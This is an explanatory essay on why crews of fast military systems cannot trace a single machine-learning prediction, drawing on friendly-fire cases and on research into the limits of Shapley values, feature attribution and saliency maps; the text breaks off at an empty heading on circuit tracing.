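# Why operators of fast military systems cannot trace a single machine-learning prediction

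## What tracing a single prediction involves and how much time there is

Armed forces use software to identify aircraft, find vehicles in drone video, rank possible targets and recommend what to do about them. Older software follows rules that engineers wrote, while newer software often contains a learned model, a program that gets its behaviour from training on examples. A prediction, or output, is what the model returns for one input, such as a label, a score or a recommendation. Tracing a prediction means working back from an action to the prediction behind it, and then to the reasons for that prediction. People who use these systems in combat can seldom do this before they must act, and with some models nobody can do it fully even afterwards.

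Operators faced this time pressure before they had machine-learning models. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, the crew of a US Army Patriot missile battery in Kuwait saw on their screen a new track, which is a radar system's running record of one moving object. The symbol stood for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, and the object was heading straight at them. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and their missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base, killing the pilot and navigator.

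The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises a board of inquiry's findings on where the label came from. The Patriot computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including a missing IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado fit them as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. It could reach that finding because somebody had written the criteria down, and it would have had no such list to read if a learned model had applied the label.

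### Three tasks in one phrase

Tracing a prediction means finding the output that led to the action, reconstructing how the system produced it, and explaining why the model gave that output rather than another. The obstacles differ for each task.

Finding the output to trace is trivial when there is a single label on a single screen, but it gets harder when several models feed one decision. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, describes a fictional strike built from technology that militaries already use. A translation model renders an intercepted text message as "launching soon", which sets off an emergency protocol. A risk model gives the phone's registered owner seven out of ten, the score at which the system classes someone as an enemy fighter. Object-recognition software then picks out crates and "military-aged males" on a drone feed. An investigator would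 first have to establish which of these outputs the people in charge relied on, and the commander who approved the surveillance flight had worked from a generated report.

Reconstructing a prediction requires the exact input, the exact model version, and the model's settings at that moment. With a complete stored log of these, called a provenance record, a computer can usually run the model again and get the same output. Without one, this information may soon be lost. Wood and Rebera (2026) point out in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that developers may retrain a model within months or weeks, so that a newer version replaces it before anyone has finished reviewing the old one. Some systems may also have authority to rewrite their own programs during operation, in which case nobody can say with certainty what code was running. These are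 serious problems in the field, but for most systems they are problems of record-keeping.

Explanation is a different sort of problem. A perfect rerun of the model only yields the same label a second time.

### How a network gets from input to output

Most of the models at issue are neural networks. A network takes its input as a list of numbers, for instance the brightness of every pixel in an image. In a basic network, each unit in the first layer multiplies every one of those numbers by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant and passes the sum through a simple function. With a common choice of function, one unit computes

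h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. The units of the next layer do the same with the results of the first, and so on until the last layer returns a score for each possible label. The label with the highest score is the prediction.

Training sets the weights, rather than an engineer. They start at random values. A procedure runs a batch of labelled examples through the network, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this until the error stops falling. If an image of 100 by 100 pixels feeds 1,000 units and every unit takes in every pixel, the first layer alone has ten million weights.

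One prediction can involve millions of operations, which makes tracing it back to the data "functionally impossible", writes Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy, in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024). That is true for a person. A computer can easily log every multiplication, but no entry in the log is a reason for the prediction. A written rule, by contrast, might label an object a missile if it is fast, is heading for the battery and does not answer the IFF query. A reader can point to that line, dispute it and change it. The network has no such line. Its calculation is spread across the weights, which also help to produce the model's other predictions. Some methods try to reduce the arithmetic to something readable, though formal results limit what they can deliver.

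*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) separates "prediction opacity", which concerns how a finished model gets from input to output, from "learning opacity", which concerns how training produced that model. A battery commander faces prediction opacity when asking why a track got its label. Researchers have analysed learning opacity much less, which an engineer would face when asking why training produced a model that mistakes descending jets for missiles.

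### Which systems use learned models

Many autonomous weapons contain no neural network. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, notes that the vast majority of those in use work from clear targeting parameters. Anti-radiation missiles steer towards radio signatures typical of radar stations and jammers. Anti-tank munitions detect heavy vehicles by seismic, acoustic or radar signals, and the close-in systems that shoot down missiles at short range identify their targets mainly by speed and heading. According to Wood, users of such weapons need to predict when they will work and when they won't. Wood adds that the situation is changing rapidly.

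*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes weapons that need machine learning to function from conventional ones. The Israeli Harpy, a radar-seeking drone of the late 1980s, is conventional by this test because its simple tracking functions behave predictably. The Russian Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target, reportedly uses AI for targeting, as does the South Korean Cheongeom anti-tank missile. Developers trained the Cheongeom's algorithm on more than 800,000 frames of target images, according to a description quoted in *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026).

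Decision-support systems gather data and recommend options to a person who makes the decision. Wood and colleagues date them to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate hand-built decision trees. Developers now increasingly train them on data, and many products mix the two approaches. In MetaConstellation, a data-integration platform from the American company Palantir, learned models detect and track objects, while user-defined rules trigger the notifications. An operator of such a system may be able to read exactly which rule triggered an alert (say, three armoured vehicles within five kilometres) without knowing why the model classified those three shapes as armoured vehicles.

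### Why people cannot see inside

A system is opaque when people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how one became the other. The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in 2016, and *Data over dialogue* (2025), a work on medical AI, restates them. The first is intentional concealment, where the developer keeps the workings inside the organisation. The second is technical illiteracy, where the workings are open to inspection but the user lacks the training to interpret them. The third is a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over very many variables and the way people reason.

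Sullivan expects military systems to suffer from all three. Targeting software is classified, and few people outside the field could understand it even if it weren't. In principle, an investigator could get a security clearance and an operator could take a course, but the mismatch would remain even for an expert with full access. Sullivan therefore considers it the greatest challenge. Wood and Rebera similarly distinguish opacity in practice, where a competent person could understand the model given unlimited time, from opacity in principle, where no user or developer could. They think virtually all models trained on large datasets have both.

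Researchers disagree about how much of this opacity is unavoidable. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) treats it as a lasting structural property of large networks. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) replies, in effect, that organisations choose to use those networks. It argues that opaque models often perform only slightly better than explainable ones, that organisations can disclose much that is useful even about models they cannot explain, and that those who plead technical opacity may be avoiding accountability. The two positions are compatible because the choice of model depends on the task. An organisation that scores people on a short table of features could often use a small model that an analyst can read. Software that must recognise a vehicle in a video frame leaves much less choice, because nobody has managed to write good rules for what a vehicle looks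 like in pixels.

### Words for what an operator might get to see

*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies research review for the US military, divides transparency into two parts. Display transparency is real-time information about what a system is doing, what it will do next and how uncertain its output is. For example, a screen might read "missile, 62 per cent, no IFF reply, launch in 20 seconds". Explainability is the ability to give the reasons for an output after the fact, as when an engineer shows the crew the next morning that the aircraft's angle of descent was the deciding factor in its classification.

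A local explanation is an account of why a model gave one particular output, such as "This track got the label because of its steep descent." A statement about the model's general behaviour, such as "The model gives a lot of weight to descent angle," is not a local explanation. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recommends putting local explanations on the display so that users can check individual decisions. Many local explanations take the form of feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a share of the credit for the output, often as a coloured overlay on an image.

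That check works only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects what the model computed. Suppose a model learned to recognise tanks from photographs in which the tanks always stood on sand, and its score now depends mostly on the sand. An overlay that highlights the gun turret would look right to an operator but misrepresent what the model relied on. According to *Brokerage in the Black Box*, explanations designed for human readers often obscure the real mechanism, while faithful ones remain too hard to understand.

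*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020) distinguishes the demand that a system be predictable, meaning that it does what people expect, from the demand that it do so for reasons people can understand. A system can meet one demand and fail the other, and it is contested whether operators need to understand the reasons at all.

### The time budgets

The time budget is the interval between when an output arrives and when someone must act on it or reject it. It varies greatly with the task.

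Missile defence allows the least time. Fortune reported in 2024 that fire from the Houthi movement in Yemen had at times left American sailors "just seconds" to respond. In December of that year, the cruiser USS Gettysburg launched missiles at two American F/A-18 jets that its crew mistook for incoming cruise missiles. It hit one and missed the other, and both launches came within about a minute, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The Navy's investigators blamed poor coordination, procedural failures and faulty equipment. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists faults including a degraded data link and an identification friend or foe (IFF) system that, unknown to the sailors on watch, was not working. The reported causes do not include a learned model. A crew short of time can fail to trace a label even when conventional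 software produced it, and a learned model's opacity adds to that problem.

*Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (2026), which deals with defence against drones, goes further. It argues that a commander cannot review a model's outputs in real time, and that if a commander could, there would be little reason to use the model. This argument holds when a drone is seconds away, but it does not always hold in other cases, because a person may be able to check any one output and still need the model to handle thousands of them.

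A moving target may allow minutes. In the Airwars story, the analyst has three minutes to confirm or reject the risk score. The evidence includes four social media posts, six phone calls and three sightings near an enemy base. Checking them all would allow just under fourteen seconds per item and leave no time for the man's online contacts. Each item may also depend on another model's output, such as an automatic translation from a dialect the analyst cannot read. The analyst skips part of the evidence and confirms the score. The three-minute limit is an invented illustration of time pressure, not a measurement.

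When planners choose a target in advance, such as a bridge or a depot, an analyst can have hours or days, which is enough to go back to the original images or ask a colleague if the list of targets is short. But Israeli officials credited one system, the Gospel, with raising the number of targets in Gaza from 50 a year to more than 100 a day, as Sullivan recounts in the Lieber Institute article. At 100 targets a day, a single team working around the clock would have a little over fourteen minutes for each. More teams would allow more time, but the time per target would still depend on how fast the software produces targets as well as on how long each target stays in place.

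Inquiries have months to work. The British target was 14 weeks, and the four friendly-fire inquiries from the 2003 Iraq war took between 8 and 28 months, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report*. The Tornado inquiry took 12 months, partly because it had to wait for a technical study of the aircraft's IFF system and had trouble getting American data in a format that British systems could read. So even with written criteria and plenty of time, obtaining the evidence caused much of the delay.

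The National Academies committee expected people making decisions under time pressure to rely mainly on the real-time display, one of its two kinds of transparency. Extensive explanations, the other kind, would have to wait for a quieter moment or the review after the action, where they could improve the operator's understanding for next time. This was expert judgement, and the committee asked for research to test it. It also recorded a more pessimistic view, that operators in demanding combat will be too overloaded to evaluate an AI system's performance at all, so they must gain any understanding of it in training and briefings beforehand or in the debriefing afterwards.

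## Why theory limits the explanation of a single output

Postponing an explanation until there is more time helps only if someone can produce it then. With neural networks that is uncertain, partly because engineers lack good tools and partly because of mathematical limits. Researchers have proved that some explanations take impractically long to calculate, and that others, even when calculated correctly, do not give users the information they wanted. Most of these proofs concern feature attribution, which assigns each input feature a share of the credit for a prediction.

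### Dividing a score with Shapley values

The best-known way to divide a model's score among its input features comes from game theory. The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in the 1950s to divide a team's winnings among its players. In machine learning, the features are the players and the score is the winnings. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee named this kind of explanation SHAP in 2017.

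The calculation adds features one at a time and credits each with the change in the score when it joins. That change depends on which features are already there, so the method averages it over every possible order of joining. For a model with n features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |A|! (n − |A| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(A ∪ {i}) − v(A) ]

The sum runs over every set A of features that leaves out i. Here v(A) is the score when the model has only the features in A, and |A| is the number of features in A. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in A come before i.

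A hypothetical threat score for a radar track depends on high speed (S), a heading towards the battery (H) and no reply from the transponder (N), the device that answers identification queries.

| Features the model has | none | S | H | N | SH | SN | HN | SHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat score | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Three features can join in six orders:

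| Order of joining | S adds | H adds | N adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, H, N | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| S, N, H | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| H, S, N | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| H, N, S | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| N, S, H | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| N, H, S | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.317 | 0.317 | 0.267 |

Apart from rounding, the averages add up to the full score of 0.9. The missing reply gets the smallest share, even though it raises the score more than any other feature on its own. This happens because speed and heading raise the score much more together (by 0.5) than separately (by 0.1 each), and the method splits that surplus between them.

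The "cause" of the alarm therefore depends on what the officer wants to know. The missing reply looked most suspicious by itself, but removing either speed or heading lowers the score more, from 0.9 to 0.3, while removing the missing reply lowers it only to 0.5. The Shapley value averages a fact's effect on the score when it is considered alone, when it is added to all the others, and in every case in between.

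The shares also depend on how engineers divide the input into features. If they treat speed and heading as a single feature called "approach", the share of the missing reply rises from 0.267 to 0.3, although the model has not changed.

### The choice of baseline

Most models cannot run with a missing input. To find out what a track's score would be without its speed, someone has to substitute another speed. The substitute values make up the baseline, and choosing them means choosing what to compare the track with.

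Suppose the scores above came from filling the gaps with values from a slow aircraft that is flying away and answering queries. An analyst could just as well compare the track with a friendly jet coming home, which is fast, heads for the battery and answers queries, or with a slow object that is flying away and has no transponder. The model and the track are the same in every row below.

| Baseline object | Share of S | Share of H | Share of N | Total to explain |
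|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, flying away, answers | 0.317 | 0.317 | 0.267 | 0.9 |
| Fast, heading in, answers | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Slow, flying away, no answer | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.7 |

The missing reply gets all of the credit in one comparison and none in another, and every figure is correct. For a crew worried about shooting down its own side, the friendly jet is probably the useful comparison. But the crew could not tell from a screen showing only "speed 0.317, heading 0.317, no reply 0.267" that someone had chosen which comparison to use.

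Analysts often use many baseline objects rather than one. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three conventions. Baseline SHAP takes the missing values from a single reference input, as in the table. Interventional SHAP draws them from a population of inputs, ignoring any link to the known values, and averages the results. Conditional SHAP averages only over inputs that share the known values.

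Conditional SHAP keeps the comparisons realistic, but it can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. Suppose a model uses only the transponder signal, and most silent objects in the data are also fast. Learning that a track is fast then raises the expected score, so conditional SHAP gives speed some of the credit. An operator could easily mistake that credit for proof that the model uses speed.

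### How hard the calculation is

Three features have eight subsets, and each additional feature doubles the number. Thirty features have 1,073,741,824 subsets. At a thousand model runs per second, trying them all would take over twelve days, and longer if each subset needs an average over many baseline objects. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, with each pixel as a feature, the number of subsets has 3,011 digits.

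Some models allow shortcuts. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that when the features are statistically independent, computing Shapley values is essentially as hard as computing the model's average output. For a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, plugging in the average of every feature gives that average. The average is also easy to compute for a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, because each input follows exactly one path and a program can add up the paths' contributions. Exact Shapley values are therefore fast to compute for both kinds of model, and for sums of many trees.

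Logistic regression, one of the simplest models in use, passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that even for this model, computing the average output is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult logic puzzle. Neural networks built from such units have the same problem.

When features are not independent, as with speed, altitude and heading in real air traffic, conditional SHAP can be hard to compute even for a model that only returns one of its inputs, because every related feature may receive some credit. Marzouk and colleagues found that switching to the baseline or interventional convention makes the calculation fast again for decision trees and linear models, but not for the neural networks they studied, where the problem remains hard even with a single reference input.

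Marzouk and colleagues' proof for networks relies on a known hard problem about voting. In a committee whose members have different numbers of votes, with a quota for passing a motion, a member is a "dummy" if their votes can never change the result, however the others vote. Checking this may require searching an enormous number of combinations. Marzouk and colleagues showed how to turn any such committee into a small network, with one input per member, so that an input's Shapley value exceeds a certain threshold exactly when the member is not a dummy. A fast way to compute the value would therefore also solve the committee problem fast, which nobody expects to be possible.

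Engineers can reduce this difficulty for some networks by making them narrow. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, studied binarized networks, whose weights and internal signals are all either +1 or −1. Exact Shapley values are hard to compute for these networks even with a single hidden layer, so making them shallow is not enough. The computation required by their method grows roughly as R to the power W, where W is the number of units in a layer and R is a limit on the units' firing thresholds. If R is 10, that factor is 100,000 for a width of 5 and a 1 followed by 50 zeros for a width of 50. The method might suit a small classifier for radar tracks, but probably not one that has to recognise vehicles in video.

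### Questions that call for a reason instead of a share

An operator may not want shares. "It is fast and heading for us, and that is enough for the label" is a more natural explanation than three decimal numbers. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of explanation for models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs.

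A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. Suppose the system in the invented example raises an alarm when the score reaches 0.4, with the slow, replying aircraft as the baseline. Speed and heading are then a sufficient reason, because the score is at least 0.5 with or without a reply. The smallest change that cancels the alarm is to slow the object down or turn it away, since either lowers the score to 0.3. The missing reply is not part of the sufficient reason or the smallest change, but it would be essential to the alarm if the threshold were 0.6.

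Barceló and colleagues compared decision diagrams (a generalisation of decision trees), perceptrons (a single weighted sum with a cut-off) and neural networks. "Fast" in the table means that the running time grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. The other entries are classes of problems for which nobody knows a fast method that works in every case.

| Task | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Neural network |
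|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest change that flips the output | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check a proposed sufficient reason | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Count how many ways of filling in the unknown features give a "yes" | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Networks rank worst or joint worst on every task in the table. The difficulty of checking a reason matters particularly for operators. If a vendor's software displays "speed and heading are enough", confirming it may require a search through all the other features, which even a crew's technical staff could not always do quickly. The table also weakens the claim that decision trees are transparent in every respect, since finding the shortest reason is hard for them too.

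These worst-case results rule out a method that is fast for every network, assuming that certain classes of hard problems (NP is the best known) have no fast solutions, which is widely believed but unproved. Explaining a particular network's output for a particular track may be much easier. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge the worst-case focus as a limitation, and they do not claim that computational difficulty is the definitive measure of how interpretable a model is.

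*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) showed that explaining a single prediction remains hard even if the label need only hold, for example, 95 per cent of the time and the reason need only be fairly short. For neural networks and large collections of trees, no fast method can guarantee a reason within any fixed multiple, however large, of the length of the shortest one.

Explaining a single output is hard partly because adding a true fact about an object can make its label less likely. For example, 90 per cent of fast objects might get the label "missile", but only 60 per cent of fast objects at high altitude, because many of those are airliners. The proportion might then rise again once the heading is known. As a result, a program that starts with all the features and discards them one by one, as long as the label stays likely enough, may stop when it cannot drop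 either of two features alone, even though it could drop both at once.

This difficulty does not arise for statements about a model's general behaviour. Averaged over all inputs, an extra feature never makes the prediction less secure, so the discarding program ends with a set from which nothing more can be removed. Bassan and colleagues also proved that a similar program gets within a constant factor of the smallest set, given a fixed collection of data and independent features. An engineer can therefore get a guarantee for "these five features settle most of the model's labels" even when nobody can offer one for "these five features settled this label". Operators usually ask about a single label. The advantage does not extend to Shapley values, because Marzouk and colleagues found that their averages over all inputs are also hard to compute for networks.

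### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that users cannot rely on Shapley values to work out how a model would react to a changed input, even if a computer could deliver the exact values instantly.

The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Complete means that the shares add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's share depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients moves the input step by step from the baseline to its actual value and accumulates the model's sensitivity to each feature along the way.

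An invented model with one feature shows why the theorem holds. It scores tracks by speed alone and gives 0.8 to a track at 300 metres per second. Its average score over the baseline tracks is 0.3. Completeness then forces the share of speed to be 0.5. But there are many such models:

- One gives 0.8 to everything between 280 and 320 metres per second.
- Another rises from 0.6 to 1.0 over that range.
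- A third falls from 1.0 to 0.6.

As long as each model's scores outside the range bring its average to 0.3, the attribution is 0.5 for all three models. Yet a slightly slower track would get the same threat score from the first model, a lower score from the second and a higher score from the third. A commander therefore cannot tell from the attribution whether a slightly slower track would look less threatening.

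The example also shows what the theorem assumes. The feature must be able to vary around its current value, and some of the baseline must lie outside the range in question, because otherwise there would be no distant scores to adjust. The class of possible models must also include ones that combine any behaviour inside the range with straight-line pieces outside it, which ordinary neural networks can do.

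Under these assumptions, take any rule for deciding from the attribution whether the model behaves one way or another near the input. Its sensitivity is the probability that it detects the behaviour when it is present, and its specificity is the probability that it correctly reports its absence, both measured on the models for which the rule does worst. The theorem is

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

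Tossing a coin already achieves equality, with 0.5 for each. No rule based on the attribution can promise anything better.

This result concerns guarantees, so an attribution may still point the right way for many actual models. Bilodeau and colleagues examined that possibility using much simpler one-feature models, curves of the form axⁿ − x with a drawn at random. For a range of baselines, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the model's true direction of change between a quarter and a half of the time. In their experiments with trained networks, SHAP and Integrated Gradients also performed near chance on most tasks.

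Several methods still work despite the theorem. Attributions correctly recover the behaviour of a linear model. The gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each feature, is reliable for sufficiently small changes in any smooth model. The theorem does not apply to the gradient because it does not satisfy completeness. Anyone who can run the model repeatedly can also change the input and see how the output changes.

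Testing how a model reacts to changes in one feature takes only a few runs, but testing several features together takes many more. Bilodeau and colleagues considered a model whose output cannot change faster than its input, and asked whether a 5 per cent change in the input could move the output by more than 1 per cent. By their formula, five random trials on one feature detect such a reaction at least 92 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. When ten features can vary together, reaching 90 per cent takes about 20,000 trials, and the number grows exponentially as more features are added.

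*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attributions cannot represent even some very simple functions when the input contains one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead of individual ones. That would suit speed and heading in the threat example, where most of the effect comes from their combination, but someone still has to decide which features belong together or train a model to do so.

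### Equally accurate models that disagree

Training could have produced a different model that performed just as well, because different random starting weights usually lead to different final weights. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of their datasets from different starting weights and got similar accuracy from all ten. When many models perform equally well, researchers call it model multiplicity, or the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

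Two models with similar accuracy can give different outputs. Suppose two models each sort 1,000 test tracks into "missile" and "aircraft" with 95 per cent accuracy, so each gets 50 wrong. If they get the same 50 wrong, they agree on every track. If their errors do not overlap, they disagree on 100 tracks, or one in ten. The accuracy figures do not limit how often the models disagree on tracks unlike those in the test.

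Suppose that every missile in the training data was fast and did not answer queries, while every aircraft was slow and did answer. One model could learn to rely on speed and another on the missing reply, and both would classify that data perfectly. The first model would classify a fast jet that answers queries as a missile, and the second would classify it as an aircraft. Before that jet appeared, the developers would have had no reason to prefer either model.

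If the first model were in service, a faithful explanation would be that it classified the jet as a missile because the jet was fast. That explanation is correct but leaves out that training happened to settle on speed, and the finished model contains no record that it could have settled on something else. This is part of what the first section called learning opacity, and it would matter to an investigator trying to decide whether the fault lay with the data, the developers or bad luck.

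Engineers can detect multiplicity by training several models on the same data and running them side by side. When the models disagree about a track, its label depends partly on chance differences in training, and a display could warn the operator of this without explaining any of the models. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models trained on the same flawed data may well make the same mistake.

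### What more time or an approximation would fix

Some of these limits are limits of time, but faster computers help very little. Each added feature doubles the number of subsets, so a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more features by brute force. A computer that ran a model a million times per second for the twelve months of the Tornado inquiry could run it on every subset of 44 features.

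Other limits would remain even with an infinitely fast computer. Whether to compare a suspicious track with a friendly jet or with a slow aircraft flying away depends on what the person wants to know, so no calculation can settle it. Bilodeau and colleagues also showed that even an exact attribution lacks information about nearby inputs. An investigator can get that information by running the model again, and can study chance effects of training by retraining it, but cannot do either by examining the attribution more closely.

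Approximate Shapley values may be enough in practice, and a program can estimate them by averaging each feature's contribution over a random sample of the orders in which features can join, instead of trying every order. For a score between 0 and 1 and a fixed baseline, a standard statistical bound shows that about 3,000 random orders are enough to estimate one feature's share to within 0.05, with 95 per cent confidence. The number of orders needed is the same for 30 features as for 10,000. The hardness results for Shapley values above still hold, because they concern exact calculation.

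Such an estimate is less useful when more features share the credit. An error of 0.05 hardly matters when the shares are around 0.3, as in the threat example. But if a score of 0.9 is spread over 10,000 pixels, the average share is 0.00009, and the error is far larger than the share itself. Bilodeau and colleagues had this problem with images and followed the usual practice of blocking out whole groups of pixels at once, which again requires deciding how to form the groups. Other methods, such as KernelSHAP, fit an approximate answer from a sample of subsets. Marzouk and colleagues note that these scale better but lack formal guarantees about the resulting explanations. According to *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021), even the approximation is provably hard for some types of model.

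Sampling is also a poor way to establish that something never happens. If a program varies the other features 3,000 times and "missile" stays on the screen every time, the analyst can be 95 per cent confident that exceptions make up less than about one in a thousand of the cases it samples from. Exceptions may still exist, and they may include the friendly jet with a broken transponder. In a related result, Barceló and colleagues proved that a fast program can estimate the proportion of "yes" outputs to within a small percentage of its true value for a perceptron, but not for networks in general. This limit matters most when the proportion is tiny.

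The approximation argument is strongest when the operator has one precise question. The system can answer "Would it still be a missile if it had answered?" without attribution. It changes one input, runs the model again and reports that the score falls from 0.9 to 0.5, which takes about as much computation as the original prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly conclude that defining the task concretely often makes a direct method possible. But it is hard for a crew to know which question to ask, and a list of what-if results for every pair or trio of features soon becomes too long to read.

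A more radical reply is to change the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model that the company Guide Labs trained to be explainable from the start. Just before its output, the model passes its internal signals through a layer of labelled concepts, and each final score is the exact sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder. Guide Labs also hid parts of the text during training, so removing a word to test its importance gives the model a kind of input it was trained on. Despite these constraints, it scored within about 10 per cent of the benchmark average of comparable models trained with two to sixteen times as much computing power.

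This solves part of the problem, because an exact sum is easy to divide into shares. It also makes "no information" a less artificial baseline, although a crew comparing a track with a friendly jet would still need a different one. But the concepts come from an ordinary large network. If such a design labelled a track "missile" because the concept "steep fast descent" was strongly active, an engineer could read off that concept's exact share, but explaining why the network had detected a steep fast descent would run into the same difficulties.

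## What tests of explanation methods have found, and how long the methods take

Despite these limits, approximate explanations can still be useful, and researchers can test whether a method provides them. They usually change the model or its input and check whether the result fits the explanation. The methods also differ greatly in speed. A program can colour in an image to explain its label a few hundredths of a second after the model assigns it, whereas mapping the steps inside a language model took trained researchers hours in 2025 and still takes computers minutes.

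### Heat maps for images

A heat map colours each part of an image by its importance for the label. To make one, gradient methods run the network forward to compute the label, then run a backward pass to work out how much a tiny change in each pixel would alter the label's score. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, stops the backward pass at one of the last layers and gives a coarser map. SmoothGrad repeats the calculation on many slightly noisy copies of the image and averages the results.

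Masking methods need no access to the inside of the model. In RISE, which Vitali Petsiuk, Abir Das and Kate Saenko published in 2018, a program covers random patches of the image, runs the model, records the score and repeats this thousands of times. A pixel's importance is the average score of the masked images in which that pixel was visible. If "tank" scores 0.5 on average but 0.7 when the turret is visible, RISE marks the turret as important. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another.

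Suppose a forward pass takes 10 milliseconds and a backward pass takes 20. (These are round numbers for illustration, since real times depend on the model and the hardware.)

| Method | Passes after the label appears | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 backward | 0.02 seconds |
| SmoothGrad with 50 copies | 50 forward, 50 backward | 1.5 seconds |
| RISE with 4,000 masks | 4,000 forward | 40 seconds |
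| RISE with 8,000 masks | 8,000 forward | 80 seconds |

The Patriot crew in 2003 had about a minute, so the last method would have finished too late if it ran one mask at a time. Hardware that processed 20 masked images at once would cut the 80 seconds to four, which is fast enough for a single photograph. Live video at 30 frames per second would need 240,000 passes for each second of footage, which would take that hardware two minutes.

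A map that is quick to compute does not help if it has little to do with the model. Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a model's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and redrew the map after each step. A map that reflects what the network learned should change a great deal, because the network can no longer recognise anything. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but Guided Backpropagation, a method people liked for its crisp pictures, produced nearly the same picture after the upper layers were randomised. The researchers pointed out that such maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without using any trained model.

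Another common test deletes the pixels that an explanation map highlights and measures how the model's score changes. If the map is faithful, deleting the brightest pixels first should make the score fall quickly. But the score may fall only because a photograph full of grey holes is unlike anything in the training data. In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues avoided this problem by deleting the highlighted pixels from every training image and retraining the network from scratch. If those pixels carried the information, the new network should do badly. For many popular methods, it did no worse than a network trained on images with pixels deleted at random.

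Different methods also give different maps for the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on tables, text and images, and found that they often disagreed about which features mattered most and in what order. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had run into such conflicts at work and had no principled way to settle them. Two maps can disagree without either being wrong, because two methods can measure different things, just as two baselines give different Shapley values. But an officer who saw one map highlight the gun barrel and another highlight the sand would be no better informed about whether to trust the label.

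Later work suggests that the tests themselves are less decisive than they seemed. Alexander Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that meaningless, noisy maps easily pass the randomisation test, because a noisy map never looks much like the previous one. They also found that strong signals from the lower layers tend to persist when only the layers above them are randomised, so a faithful map should keep some of its original appearance. The test is therefore better at exposing a bad method than at ranking the others. Sun (2026) concludes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that no single form of explanation or measure of quality is enough for every task.

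Sun's thesis concerns text, where the equivalent of a heat map highlights words. A program can compute the highlights by masking words, taking gradients, estimating Shapley values or fitting a simple model to the complicated one's behaviour near the input. In a fact-checking example, the name "Rodney" appears in both the claim and the evidence, and this match supports the verdict. Highlighting each word separately does not show the match. Scores for pairs of words can, but they leave out the steps between the words and the answer.

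### Tracing circuits in language models

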